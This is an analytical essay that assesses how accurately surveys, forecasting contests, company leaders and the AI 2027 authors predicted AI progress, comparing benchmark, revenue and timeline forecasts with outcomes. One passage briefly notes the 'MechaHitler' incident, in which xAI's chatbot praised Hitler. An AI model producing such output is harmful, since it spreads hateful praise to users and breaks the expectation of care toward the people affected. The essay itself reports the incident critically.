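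The best-informed insiders may be missing from such contests. A commenter on Steinhardt's results, who had taken part in both the Hypermind contest and the 2022 tournament, said they had skipped the MMLU question because they had known GPT-4's score for months before the public did. People with close ties to a laboratory could presumably be very accurate if they were free to use what they know.

### Two biases that cancelled out

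Metaculus did less well on a longer list of questions. *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* (Prieto, 2023) reviewed forecasts that Open Philanthropy, a funder of work on AI risk, had commissioned in 2019. By June 2023, 69 of the 111 questions had clear answers. They covered benchmark scores, computing power, the number of new papers in branches of AI, and economic measures such as the value of technology companies.

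The forecasts showed no overall bias because the forecasters expected too little progress on benchmarks and too much growth in computing power and papers, and these errors cancelled. With a different mix of questions, the same crowd could have looked too cautious or too enthusiastic about AI. Prieto doubts that all the questions measured AI progress. Some concerned supercomputers that mostly run numerical simulations, and the number of papers in a six-month period may depend more on conference deadlines than on growth in the field.

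Prieto measured accuracy with a score that is zero for a forecast that spreads probability evenly over all possible answers, and higher for better forecasts. The crowd averaged 0.70, compared with 2.17 for all numerical questions on Metaculus. Questions with more forecasters did not have better scores, but every question had at least 25, and according to the formula for a group's average error, adding forecasters beyond that number improves accuracy little.

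An earlier contest on a separate part of the site had gone much better. Its participants, a mix of top Metaculus forecasters and AI safety experts, averaged 1.77 on numerical questions and showed no sign of bias. This is a rare case where a selected group can be compared with an open crowd on AI questions, and the selected group looks far more accurate. But it answered only 11 numerical questions, and they were different from the crowd's, so easier questions could explain much of the difference. The mix of participants also makes it impossible to tell whether forecasting skill or knowledge of AI helped more.

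### What 421 like-minded people expected of 2025

The best record of a like-minded group's forecasts comes from a survey that the website AI Digest ran with researchers from the AI Futures Project, which wrote the AI 2027 scenario. Between 30 November 2024 and 20 January 2025, 421 people predicted the state of AI at the end of 2025.

AI Digest (2025) promoted the survey through its Twitter account, mailing list and networks, and several well-known AI researchers shared their forecasts, which may have brought in their followers. Nearly three-quarters of respondents had some professional or academic experience of AI, but most of them had five years or less. Half expected that by 2030 AI would do every cognitive task better and more cheaply than human workers. Three-quarters saw more than a 10 percent chance that the outcome would be extremely bad, such as human extinction.

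The respondents therefore had similar opinions and probably relied on many of the same sources. But anyone could take part, and nobody measured how many of them knew one another, so the survey is a better test of like-mindedness than of close ties.

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, compared the median forecasts with the outcomes.

| Question | Latest figure given in the survey | Median forecast | Outcome |
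|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (open-ended machine-learning problems; 1 equals a strong human solution) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (repairing real software) | 55%, later 72% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (hacking competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (everyday computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2%, later 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
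| Americans naming technology as the country's most important problem | About 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% |

These are good forecasts for a year in which most of the scores rose steeply. The forecast for FrontierMath was nearly perfect, but partly by luck. In December 2024, while the survey was open, OpenAI announced that its model o3 had scored about 24 percent, up from a previous best of 2 percent. Binksmith, Dean and Lifland (2025) report in *AI 2025 Forecasts* that the median respondent before the announcement had expected a lower score than that by the end of 2025. Those who answered afterwards overreacted to the news and expected somewhat too much, so the overall median, which combined the two groups, came out about right.

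Some other comparisons are also inexact. The RE-Bench outcome comes from one model on five of the seven problems, and stronger models might have scored higher. OSWorld's maintainers changed most of its tasks in July 2025, so respondents were forecasting a somewhat different test from the one that models took in December.

The survey listed 35 percent as the best score on Cybench, a hacking test, but US government testers had already measured 45 percent. Respondents predicted a rise of 27 points, to 62 percent. The same rise from 45 percent would have put their forecast at 72 percent, still 10 points below the actual score of 82 percent. Some respondents had also expected AI companies to avoid publishing high scores because they would draw scrutiny.

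An outdated figure contributed to the revenue error too. The $4.7 billion starting point used OpenAI's revenue from August 2024, and Epoch AI puts the true total for the end of that year at about $6.4 billion. The median forecast implied 3.4-fold growth, which would have given about $22 billion from the correct starting figure and removed roughly 40 percent of the error. The rest came from underestimating growth, since revenue rose almost fivefold in a year. Everyone saw the same starting figure, so a larger sample would not have helped, and even good forecasters made the mistake. Cotra came third in the survey overall but predicted revenue of about $17 billion, as she wrote on Planned Obsolescence.

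Respondents expected about three times as much public concern as there was. In the 2022 tournament, the participants most worried about AI also overestimated how worried other people were. Alternatively, respondents may simply have picked a small round number such as 2, which has few whole numbers below it.

Respondents were fairly good at judging their own uncertainty. They could choose to give a range that they thought had an 80 percent chance of containing the outcome. On each of the five benchmarks, between 70 and 87 percent of these ranges contained the outcome, much closer to the target than the Covid-19 experts came. For revenue, only 58 percent did. But little more than a third of respondents gave usable ranges, and they may have been the more careful ones.

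### Short timelines and long timelines

People who expected human-level AI by 2030 also tended to forecast higher benchmark scores, but they were not more accurate. Their accuracy scores on the benchmark questions averaged −0.01, compared with 0.06 for people who expected it later, and the difference was not statistically significant. Higher scores are better, and individual totals ranged from about −6 to 2.

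The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* observes that it would be naive to infer that human-level AI is on track for 2030, the survey respondents' median date, because they were about right on benchmarks. Respondents who expected it later were just as accurate, so the same reasoning would support their dates too. Epoch AI explains that someone may expect rapid progress on benchmarks over the next year and still think human-level AI is far off, because they consider high scores weak evidence that AI can do real jobs.

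Good results one year also don't guarantee good results the next. Cotra's forecasts for 2025 were too high on most benchmarks. For the end of 2026, she predicted that AI could succeed about half the time on software tasks that take a human expert 24 hours, up from about five hours. By early March, that forecast already seemed clearly too low to her, as she reports in Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026).

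### Ten forecasters at Harvard

A much smaller group of about ten people, from a student organization that studies risks from AI, answered many of the same questions in February 2025. Their forecasts are on Metaculus' *Harvard's AI Safety Student Team* page, and their RE-Bench forecast appears under Metaculus' *What will be the best normalized score achieved* (2025).

| Question | Harvard group | AI Digest survey | Outcome |
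|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | 1.45 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 94% | 88% | 81% |
| Cybench | 81% | 62% | 82% |
| FrontierMath | 73% | 40% | 41% |
| Revenue | $18 billion | $16 billion | $30 billion |
| Public concern | 1.2% | 2% | 0.6% |

Each group was closer on three of the six questions. The Harvard group expected higher scores on all four benchmarks. Its forecast was therefore almost exactly right on Cybench, where progress was unexpectedly fast, but badly wrong on FrontierMath. Its members also seem to have been more worried than the survey's respondents. Six of them answered a question about the long-run impact of human-level AI, and their median estimate of the chance that it would be extremely negative was 71 percent.

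An open crowd overestimated FrontierMath scores much as the small group of worried students did, so the students' error may not have come from talking one another into high forecasts. On Metaculus' *What will be the best performance on FrontierMath by December 31st 2025?* (2024), the median of 15 forecasters was 66 percent in early 2025. Both groups had seen o3's result and probably expected the jump to continue. The open crowd did better on software repair, with a median of 79.8 percent on Metaculus' *What will be the best performance on SWE-bench Verified*, but only five people made forecasts.

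### Help with biological weapons

The survey also asked whether OpenAI would rate the danger from one of its models as "high" for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons by the end of 2025. The median respondent gave this a 30 percent chance and the Harvard group 65 percent. The organisers resolved the question as "yes", though in May they had expected to call it ambiguous because OpenAI had changed its rating system.

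Many respondents correctly doubted that models would invent new kinds of threat. But a model could also earn the rating by giving people with basic training meaningful help in creating a known threat, and these respondents underestimated how soon that would happen.

In a 2025 study of forecasts about AI and biological risk, both biologists and superforecasters underestimated how well AI would perform on a virology test. Epoch AI describes them as drastically underestimating how much AI could help people with virology work. Biologists may be as much outsiders as superforecasters on such a question, because neither expertise in biology nor skill at forecasting requires someone to follow how quickly AI models are improving.

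### Different questions on different dates

These contests are not a controlled comparison of insiders and outsiders, because the groups mostly answered different questions at different times. A difference of a few weeks in when people forecast can matter more than who they are. The median forecast for FrontierMath was below 24 percent among the survey's early respondents, but around 70 percent in both the Harvard group and the open crowd a couple of months later. The result of a contest between the early respondents and the Harvard group would have depended largely on who had heard about o3.

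The contests suggest that forecasters who followed AI closely had an advantage on benchmarks from 2022 onward, since Steinhardt, the Metaculus crowd and the tournament's experts all did better than the paid generalists. That advantage didn't extend to revenue or public opinion in the 2025 survey. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports forecasts from a panel, begun in 2025, that asks experts, superforecasters and the public the same questions in the same period, which avoids comparing forecasts made at different times.

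## Large surveys of AI experts, superforecasters and the public

The Forecasting Research Institute has run the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) since June 2025, asking experts, superforecasters and the public the same questions. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes a panel of 339 experts, 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the American public. The experts are 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 policy specialists. Everyone answers five or six questions roughly once a month.

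These experts work in different professions for many different employers, and nobody has measured the ties between them. LEAP therefore shows how much knowledge of AI and forecasting skill each contribute to accuracy, but provides little evidence about the effect of belonging to a close-knit group.

### Who answers

The institute invited highly cited AI researchers, economists who study technology, contributors to leading AI models and staff of influential think tanks. Experts earn $2,000 for a full year, superforecasters $1,000 and members of the public $8 per survey, with prizes for accurate forecasts and good explanations. The median superforecaster spent 90 minutes on each of the first three surveys, compared with 44 minutes for the median expert and 29 for the median member of the public. Any advantage the superforecasters show may come partly from this extra effort.

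Of the 67 superforecasters the institute invited, 60 took part. Only about 280 of the roughly 4,000 experts on its lists completed a survey, and others joined on a colleague's recommendation. About 28 percent of the experts who responded had ties to effective altruism, compared with 14 percent of those invited, though the institute's definition was broad enough to include anyone whose work focuses on AI safety. Employees of the top AI laboratories made up 18 percent of those invited and 8 percent of those who responded.

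Murphy and colleagues gave less weight to over-represented groups and more to under-represented ones, and the main results hardly changed. But weighting can only correct for recorded traits. If the laboratory staff who expect the fastest progress are too busy to answer surveys, giving more weight to their colleagues' answers won't recover the missing views.

The four kinds of expert gave very similar forecasts. In 408 comparisons between pairs of groups, the institute found 32 statistically significant differences, when chance alone would produce about 20. Superforecasters were statistically indistinguishable from experts on 69 percent of forecasts about AI progress and expected less progress on 26 percent. Individuals disagreed far more than groups did, and on many questions knowing whether someone is an economist or an engineer barely helps predict their forecast.

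### Forecasts that AI has already passed

*Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compares some of the panel's forecasts with what has happened since. Todd joined the panel in August 2025.

| Question | Median forecast | Latest figure |
|---|---|---|
| METR's 80% time horizon, end of 2026 | Experts 3.4 hours, superforecasters 3.5, public 3 | 3.1 hours on 8 May 2026 |
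| FrontierMath, end of 2030 | Experts 75%, public 50% | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), end of 2026 | Experts 14% | At least 33% around the end of 2025 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), end of 2030 | Experts 33% | At least 33% around the end of 2025 |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, end of 2026 | Superforecasters $90 billion | $100 billion by July 2026 |

METR's 80 percent time horizon is the length of software task, measured by how long it takes a human expert, that an AI completes 80 percent of the time. The panel forecast it between 20 April and 11 May 2026, when the record was 1.5 hours. On 8 May METR published a figure of 3 hours 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. This figure was already above the public's median forecast and within half an hour of the experts' and superforecasters' medians, with more than seven months of the year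 left.

The same survey asked when the horizon would reach eight hours, and *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports median answers of 2028 for superforecasters, 2030 for experts and 2037 for the public. Together with the forecasts for 2026, these dates imply a sharp slowdown. The experts expected the horizon to more than double in eight months, then take about four years to slightly more than double again. Superforecasters expected that second increase to take about two years.

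FrontierMath contains problems that might take a mathematics PhD student several days. When the panel first forecast it in the summer of 2025, only 23 percent of experts expected AI to score 90 percent or more by the end of 2030. AI reached that score about four years early. Todd had expected a score of 32 percent by the end of 2026, which was more than most panelists did. The typical panelist therefore expected a lower score for the end of 2026 than the AI Digest respondents had forecast for the end of 2025. Those respondents answered about half a year before the panel, and their forecast of 40 percent was almost exactly right. On this question, volunteers who followed AI closely and mostly expected it to advance quickly did much better than a carefully sampled panel of prominent experts.

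The LiveCodeBench Pro result is less impressive than it looks. Experts forecast scores on this set of hard programming problems between 20 November and 20 December 2025. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33 percent soon afterwards. Todd puts the best score at the end of 2025 at 53 percent. But a reader of the institute's post pointed out that the set had only 15 problems, so 33 percent means five correct answers. The four best earlier models had solved one problem each, and together they had solved three different ones. A model that can solve a third of such problems would get between two and eight right on 95 percent of sets this size. The experts' forecasts were too low, but a few more or fewer correct answers would greatly change the size of their error.

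At least one error came from a figure shown to all the panelists. Todd reports that most of them expected AI to assist with 4 percent of work at the end of 2025, when the actual share was 5.7 percent. The survey had given them a past value of 2 percent. Researchers later revised their estimate for November 2024 to a range with a midpoint of 4.1 percent, so panelists who expected AI use to double were predicting roughly the level it had already reached. An outdated revenue figure had similarly misled the AI Digest respondents.

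Todd suggests two other reasons why so many forecasts were too low. In early 2025 it wasn't clear whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so he often chose a number halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also thought about score gains in points instead of proportions. If a score rises from 5 to 10 percent in six months, adding five points every six months gives 20 percent a year later, while doubling every six months gives 40 percent.

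### A Millennium Prize problem

Epoch AI, which runs FrontierMath, discloses that OpenAI paid for the benchmark's development and has exclusive access to some of the problems. This access might raise a model's score. The panel also made a forecast about problems that nobody has solved, where such access can't help. It gave the probability that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize Problems. The Clay Mathematics Institute chose these seven problems in 2000, and only one had been solved when the panel answered.

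The median expert gave a 10 percent chance by 2027, 20 percent by 2030 and 60 percent by 2040. In September 2026, AI seems to have solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations that describe how fluids flow. Todd notes, however, that formal validation could take several years. By October, AI had also solved or advanced hundreds of other open problems.

If the solution stands, the median expert's 10 percent forecast for 2027 gets a Brier score of 0.81, although one such event doesn't prove a forecaster wrong. Superforecasters and the public would score about as badly, because their forecasts were similar. Individual experts varied much more, with a quarter putting the chance by 2030 at 50 percent or more and another quarter putting it at 10 percent or less.

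Todd's own estimate was 7 percent by the end of 2027. He had expected a wide gap between answering hard questions with known answers and having a new idea. That was a reasonable belief in 2025, and many mathematicians would presumably have agreed.

In a December 2024 survey, more than 1,000 researchers who publish at AI conferences gave a median date of about 2054 for AI solving an unsolved problem of this kind. The panel's probabilities imply even odds by about 2037. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because the panel answered months later and its question also counted substantial help from AI. Still, these researchers were the closest to the technology by profession, and their median was 28 years too late if the Navier–Stokes solution stands.

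### How conference authors' answers become a date

That survey is part of a series by the research group AI Impacts, which also ran it in 2016, 2022 and 2023. According to AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), 2,778 researchers took part in October 2023, nearly four times as many as the year before. The survey drew on researchers published in six leading venues, up from two in 2022.

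The respondents' aggregate forecast gave unaided machines a 10 percent chance of outperforming humans at every possible task by 2027, and a 50 percent chance by 2047. In the 2022 survey, the 50 percent date was 2060. Some of that shift could come from inviting different people, which a panel with fixed membership avoids.

The date also depends heavily on wording. The survey's 50 percent date for machines being able to take over every occupation was 2116, which is 69 years after its date for machines being better at every task. The two questions are nearly the same, since an occupation is presumably a bundle of tasks, and a machine that is better at every task should be able to do every job. This gap between answers from the same profession is far larger than any between experts and superforecasters on LEAP.

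*How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) examines the further choices needed to turn the answers into a date. Each respondent gives three pairs of a year and a probability. Analysts fit a smooth curve to each person's three points, then combine the curves. If five people put the chance of a milestone by 2040 at 5, 10, 20, 80 and 90 percent, the mean is 41 percent and the median is 20 percent. When opinion is split like this, the choice between mean and median can move the headline date by many years.

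LEAP's panel defined artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a commercial system that beats a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90 percent of the tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost. In spring 2026 the median expert gave an 80 percent chance that, before 2100, most panelists would agree AGI existed. Assuming that happens, the median forecast for the year was 2050. Together, the two answers imply about a 40 percent chance by 2050 and even odds in the late 2050s, although the institute's heading gives 2050 as the forecast. Superforecasters also gave an 80 percent chance, but a slightly earlier year, 2047.

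### Nine months of revisions

The panel's eighth survey, in April and May 2026, repeated a question from its first survey, from the summer of 2025. Respondents predicted where AI's impact by 2040 would rank on a ten-level scale devised by the statistician Nate Silver. Level 7 is a technology of the decade, such as credit cards, level 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity, and level 9 is a technology of the millennium, such as agriculture.

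| Group | Average expected level, 2025 | Average expected level, 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 | +0.20 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 | +0.39 |
| Public | 7.18 | 7.25 | +0.07 |

As a group, superforecasters shifted their forecasts about twice as far as experts did, which halved the gap between them. The comparison includes only the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times, so dropout didn't cause the shift, although it may have caused one in the 2022 tournament. Most individuals barely changed their forecasts. Only 15 percent raised theirs by more than one level, and 11 percent lowered theirs by that much.

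In 2022, the experts and superforecasters hardly converged after four months of argument, although they were debating extinction, which is much harder to agree on. In these surveys, the groups moved closer with little discussion. The most likely reason is news about AI, since the superforecasters had started lower and had more to revise. The institute also publishes each survey's results, so some superforecasters may have seen what the experts thought. Nobody will know until 2040 whether either group moved in the right direction.

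### A vote share reported as a probability

One LEAP result spread widely in a form the survey question didn't support. The first survey described scenarios of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by 2030. In the rapid scenario, AI writes prize-worthy novels and independently develops new cancer treatments. Murphy and colleagues originally reported that the average expert gave rapid progress a 23 percent chance and slow progress a 28 percent chance. They contrasted the 23 percent figure with the predictions of AI company leaders.

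The survey asked what percentage of panelists would choose each scenario in 2030. Suppose one expert is certain that 23 percent of panelists will choose "rapid", while another sees a 23 percent chance that all of them will and a 77 percent chance that none will. Both should answer 23 percent, even though the first expert sees no chance that a majority will choose "rapid".

Readers on the Effective Altruism Forum made this objection in November 2025, including under *Introducing LEAP*, the institute's launch post. One of the researchers at first defended the figures as probabilities, arguing that a forecast of the panel's later judgment is a forecast of which scenario fits best. By early December the institute had reworded the paper and the post to present the figures as expected shares of panelists. The 23 percent figure therefore doesn't measure how likely experts thought the company leaders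 were to be right.

A second complaint was that the scenarios left no option for experts who expected less progress than the slow one. Even in that scenario, AI can handle about half of the freelance programming jobs that take a person eight hours, and household robots make coffee in some homes. The researcher replied that the question asked for the best match, and that some respondents thought the slow scenario had already arrived.

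### Todd's ranking, and the company leaders

In October 2026 Todd ranked groups of forecasters on their accuracy over the previous 18 months. He concluded that superforecasters and the public had underestimated AI progress most, that experts had also underestimated it but by less, and that leaders of AI companies had been slightly too optimistic. He suggested that when one of these leaders says "in six months", people should read it as "in six to 18 months".

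Some evidence supports the bottom of this ranking. The Forecasting Research Institute found that superforecasters in the 2022 tournament also underestimated benchmark scores more than the tournament's experts did. LEAP's superforecasters usually expected less progress than experts where the two groups differed, but they expected AI to reach METR's eight-hour mark two years sooner. They also gave the earliest date for AI beating superforecasters at forecasting, with a median of 2028, against 2030 for experts and 2033 for the public. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* reports those figures and disputes the institute's summary of them. In July 2026 the institute judged that AI had probably matched superforecasters, which makes the earliest date look the most accurate.

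"Almost everyone" is also too strong, because the small crowd on Metaculus greatly overestimated the FrontierMath score for the end of 2025.

Todd chose his questions after seeing the outcomes, and he had argued in March 2025 that AGI by 2030 was a serious possibility. He is candid about his own misses, but that doesn't remove the selection problem. He relies on two benchmarks, along with METR's time horizon, AI use at work and company revenue, all of which rise when models improve. If the errors on five such questions have a pairwise correlation of 0.5, the five provide less evidence than two independent questions would. He agrees that most forecasters were right to expect little change in the wider economy by now.

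Scoring forecasts before their deadline biases the count towards forecasts that were too low. A record score can only go up, so a forecast for 2030 can prove too low in 2026 but can't prove too high until 2030. Most of Todd's comparisons score forecasts early. His own forecast of $225 billion in revenue for the leading AI companies by the end of 2026 may turn out too high, but he can't know until the year ends. The bias doesn't explain the errors in the FrontierMath forecasts, which AI passed years early.

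The verdict on company leaders is the weakest part, because the leaders disagree with one another. In December 2024 Elon Musk of xAI thought it increasingly likely that AI would be smarter than any single human by the end of 2025. In January 2025 Dario Amodei of Anthropic said AI would be better than almost all humans at almost everything by 2026 or 2027. In August 2025 Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind expected AGI in perhaps five to ten years.

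AI company leaders see unreleased models, which ought to help their forecasts, and their staff seem to share their outlook. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026), a survey by Anthropic, found that 91 percent of the company's staff and 39 percent of US adults expected AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030. More than half of the staff also expected AI to be able to do at least 80 percent of their own current work by then, compared with 5 percent of US workers. A single company does its own hiring and has private information, so it is much closer to an insular community than anything in LEAP. LEAP's industry members didn't stand out from its other experts, but only 20 of the 76 worked for OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or Nvidia. The gap between Anthropic's staff and the public may reflect what the staff know or who chooses to work there, and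 the 2030 outcomes will test only the first explanation.

The leaders look much worse on a different set of forecasts. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) tracks 11 prominent predictions, five of which had been settled by September 2026. The only one of the five that came true was that AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Three of the four failures came from company leaders: Musk's prediction about 2025, Amodei's that AI would write 90 percent of code, and Sam Altman's that AI agents would join the workforce in 2025. The site picks the most prominent predictions, which are likely to be the boldest, so its sample is no fairer than Todd's.

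The two verdicts differ mainly in how they count late events. If a leader gives a 90 percent chance that each of ten things will happen within six months, and all ten happen after a year, that is a good record under Todd's rule. But on questions with a six-month deadline, the same forecasts get a Brier score of 0.81, which is poor.

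## The AI 2027 authors: one small team's record

The company leaders made their forecasts separately, usually in a sentence or two. The AI Futures Project is a handful of people who forecast together, publish detailed numbers and revise them every few months. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) is a month-by-month scenario in which a fictional company, OpenBrain, automates its own research and builds superhuman AI by the end of 2027. Many of its predictions are specific enough to grade.

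### Who wrote the scenario

Daniel Kokotajlo is a former OpenAI researcher. Eli Lifland ranked first on RAND's all-time forecasting leaderboard and co-founded AI Digest, the website that ran the survey of forecasts for 2025. Thomas Larsen had done safety research at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and Romeo Dean was studying computer science at Harvard after a fellowship in AI policy. The blogger Scott Alexander rewrote their material to make it more readable.

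The team has both inside experience of an AI company and a tested forecasting record, which most of the earlier studies found only in separate groups. Its members come from the same small AI safety research and policy community, but they sought outside views by running about 25 tabletop exercises and collecting feedback from more than 100 people.

Kokotajlo wrote an earlier scenario in August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT, covering the years to 2026. By the team's own account, it got many things wrong but correctly predicted models that reason in written steps, sweeping export controls on AI chips and training runs costing $100 million. This is encouraging but hard to weigh, because other people wrote scenarios too and the ones that failed attract little attention.

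### Grading reality against the scenario

The team grades *AI 2027* with a pace multiplier, where 1 means that reality is keeping up with the scenario and 0.5 means that it is moving half as fast. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, February 2026) put overall progress on the measurable predictions at about 65 percent of the scenario's pace.

| Measure | Scenario | Outcome |
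|---|---|---|
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified, mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| OpenAI's annualised revenue, 2025 | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| Leading company valued at $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| Leading company's head start over its rivals, late 2025 | 3–9 months | 0–2 months |

Revenue was slightly ahead of the scenario, and computing power was mostly on pace. The score on SWE-bench, the software-repair test, was far behind. The team had expected it to rise 13 points from 72 percent, but it rose 2.5. Respondents to the AI Digest survey also overestimated progress on this test.

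AI's speed-up of software research, which the scenario's plot depends on, was also behind the scenario's forecast. This was mainly because Lifland and Kokotajlo had lowered their estimate of how much AI was helping in early 2025. Their new estimate for the end of 2025 was about the same as their original estimate for the scenario's starting point.

The result for METR's 80 percent time horizon depends on which curve counts as the prediction. Lifland and Kokotajlo reported that progress was at 66 percent of the predicted pace when measured against the team's originally published graph, which contained an error, and at 104 percent when measured against a central trajectory from the team's model.

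### How the average changes the grade

The 65 percent figure comes from grouping the predictions into categories and averaging the categories. Averaging the 15 individual predictions instead gives a mean of 75 percent and a median of 84 percent, because seven of the 15 concern computing power. In a simplified example, seven computing predictions form one category and are exactly on pace, while the eight others form four categories and are at half pace. The average over predictions would then be 73 percent, and the average over categories would be 60 percent.

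Small differences in the grade matter because the team uses it to forecast. In the scenario, AI goes from fully automating coding to superintelligence during 2027. The table lengthens the scenario's timeline, starting from its publication in April 2025, to match each grade.

| Pace | Full coding automation | Superintelligence |
|---|---|---|
| 84% | May 2027 | July 2028 |
| 75% | August 2027 | December 2028 |
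| 65% | December 2027 | June 2029 |
| 58% | April 2028 | End of 2029 |

The team expected computing power and staff to grow more slowly in later years, so in February it adjusted the 65 percent dates to mid-2028 and mid-2030.

Lifland and Kokotajlo chose how to score their own predictions, so they could have favoured themselves. They don't seem to have done so with the quantitative predictions, since they preferred the lower average and published their spreadsheet. They had more freedom with the qualitative predictions, most of which they judged to be on pace. For example, they had predicted that chatbots would cause no more incidents as extreme as those of 2023 and 2024. They listed the "MechaHitler" episode, in which xAI's chatbot praised Hitler, only as a potential counterexample, because their prediction had excluded behaviour that users deliberately prompt.

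*Checking in on AI-2027*, an outside review written about six months after the scenario was published, was more favorable than the team's own assessment. It concluded that the predictions for August 2025 had come true about a month late. Commenters pointed out that a month is 20 to 25 percent of the four or five months that had passed. One of them also objected to counting an 82 percent score on SWE-bench, because the model had made many attempts at each problem and used a scoring system to choose among them. The commenter calculated that progress had been a third slower than predicted even with that score included.

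By July 2026 the team's preliminary figure had risen to about 75 percent. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) gave a range of 70 to 90 percent, depending on the measures and the type of average. That range isn't directly comparable with February's figure because the team had dropped some older predictions. Removing the mid-2025 benchmark scores would tend to raise the figure, while removing the late-2025 computing predictions might lower it.

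Todd counts the scenario among the most accurate forecasts of the period, although it put the largest AI company's revenue at $38 billion for September 2026, when Anthropic was earning around $65 billion. The clearest misses by August were about politics and public opinion. China had not merged its AI projects into a national effort, and the team called its forecast of public concern about AI its biggest error. A team of AI specialists has no special knowledge of these subjects, and Lifland and colleagues say they aren't experts on China.

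### The most likely year and the median year

The scenario's authors considered 2027 the single most likely year (the mode) for superhuman AI to arrive, but their medians were later, so they did not think it would probably arrive by 2027. Alexander wrote in *Introducing AI 2027* that Kokotajlo's median had moved from 2027 to 2028 while they were working on the scenario, and that other members had medians in the late 2020s or early 2030s. He suggested reading the scenario as roughly an 80th-percentile fast case.

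The way they wrote the scenario also made its dates earlier. They wrote one period, asked what would come next, and continued to the end. Suppose a forecast has three steps, each with a 60 percent chance of taking one year and a 40 percent chance of taking three. Someone who always picks the likelier duration gets a total of three years, but the chance that all three steps go quickly is only 22 percent, and the median total is five years. This method gives early dates because a step can be delayed for a long time but can't take less than no time. One of the scenario's authors replied to this objection that they hadn't mechanically picked the likeliest event each time and had also tried to keep the whole story plausible.

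The team should therefore have expected a grade below 100 percent. If Kokotajlo's median was the middle of 2028, he expected the scenario's 21 months of events to take about 39 months, a pace of 54 percent. Lifland's median for a similar milestone was 2030, which implies about a third of the scenario's pace. A grade of 65 percent would then mean that AI had moved faster than either of them expected, unless they thought most of the delay would come later.

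This also makes the scenario hard to refute, because it would look accurate if progress were fast, while slow progress would fit the authors' later medians. The medians are a better test of the team, but they concern milestones that nobody can check yet.

### Two years of changing dates

The team's timelines lengthened during 2025 and shortened in 2026. The table shows median dates for an "automated coder", which the team defines as AI so good that a leading company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software. The April figures come from the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026).

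| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| Around the end of 2025 | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 |

Kokotajlo's median went from 2027 to late 2029 and back to 2027 in about two years, although the milestones differ slightly. Superforecasters also revise often, and forecasters should respond to news. But a median gives a false sense of precision if it is likely to move by a year within months. The team's published ranges show this uncertainty better. Lifland's 80 percent range in August, for example, ran from June 2027 to October 2070.

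Some revisions came from new measurements and others from judgment. In April, Kokotajlo lowered his estimate of the doubling time for METR's time horizon from 5.5 months to 4, partly because METR had tested new models. He also lowered his estimate of the time horizon an automated coder would need from three years to one, because Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. With a steady doubling time of four months, the second change brings the date for an automated coder forward by about six months.

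In August the team added a method based on "uplift", the factor by which AI speeds up programmers. If U is today's uplift, U* is the uplift of an automated coder, and the quantity U − 1 doubles every T months, the time remaining is

T × log₂[(U* − 1)/(U − 1)]

Kokotajlo used a current uplift of 2, a doubling time of five months and a target of 20. Reaching the target takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, which gives a date of May 2028. With his other figures unchanged, a current uplift of 1.2, the upper end of what the team took from METR's trials, moves the date to May 2029. An uplift of 4, the average in an Anthropic staff survey, moves it to September 2027. The largest uncertainty is therefore the current uplift, which METR's trials had shown people can misjudge badly.

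Lifland and colleagues were somewhat encouraged that three methods, based on uplift, revenue and time horizons, gave similar dates. But the agreement is weaker evidence because the same few people chose the inputs for all three, and they concede in a footnote that they may have been subconsciously biased toward their existing views. In the same update, Lifland wrote that his old median of 2030 now looked more right than the December 2028 date from his old model. Less than three months later, he expected a more demanding milestone to be reached in 2027.

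### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

That change came on 10 November 2026, when Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all forecast in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed development. At that point, a company would rather have only AI researchers than a team of the world's best human researchers without AI. Kokotajlo, who expected the fastest progress, had previously given even odds that this would happen before 2029. The team also gave a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI would beat top experts at virtually every task before 2028.

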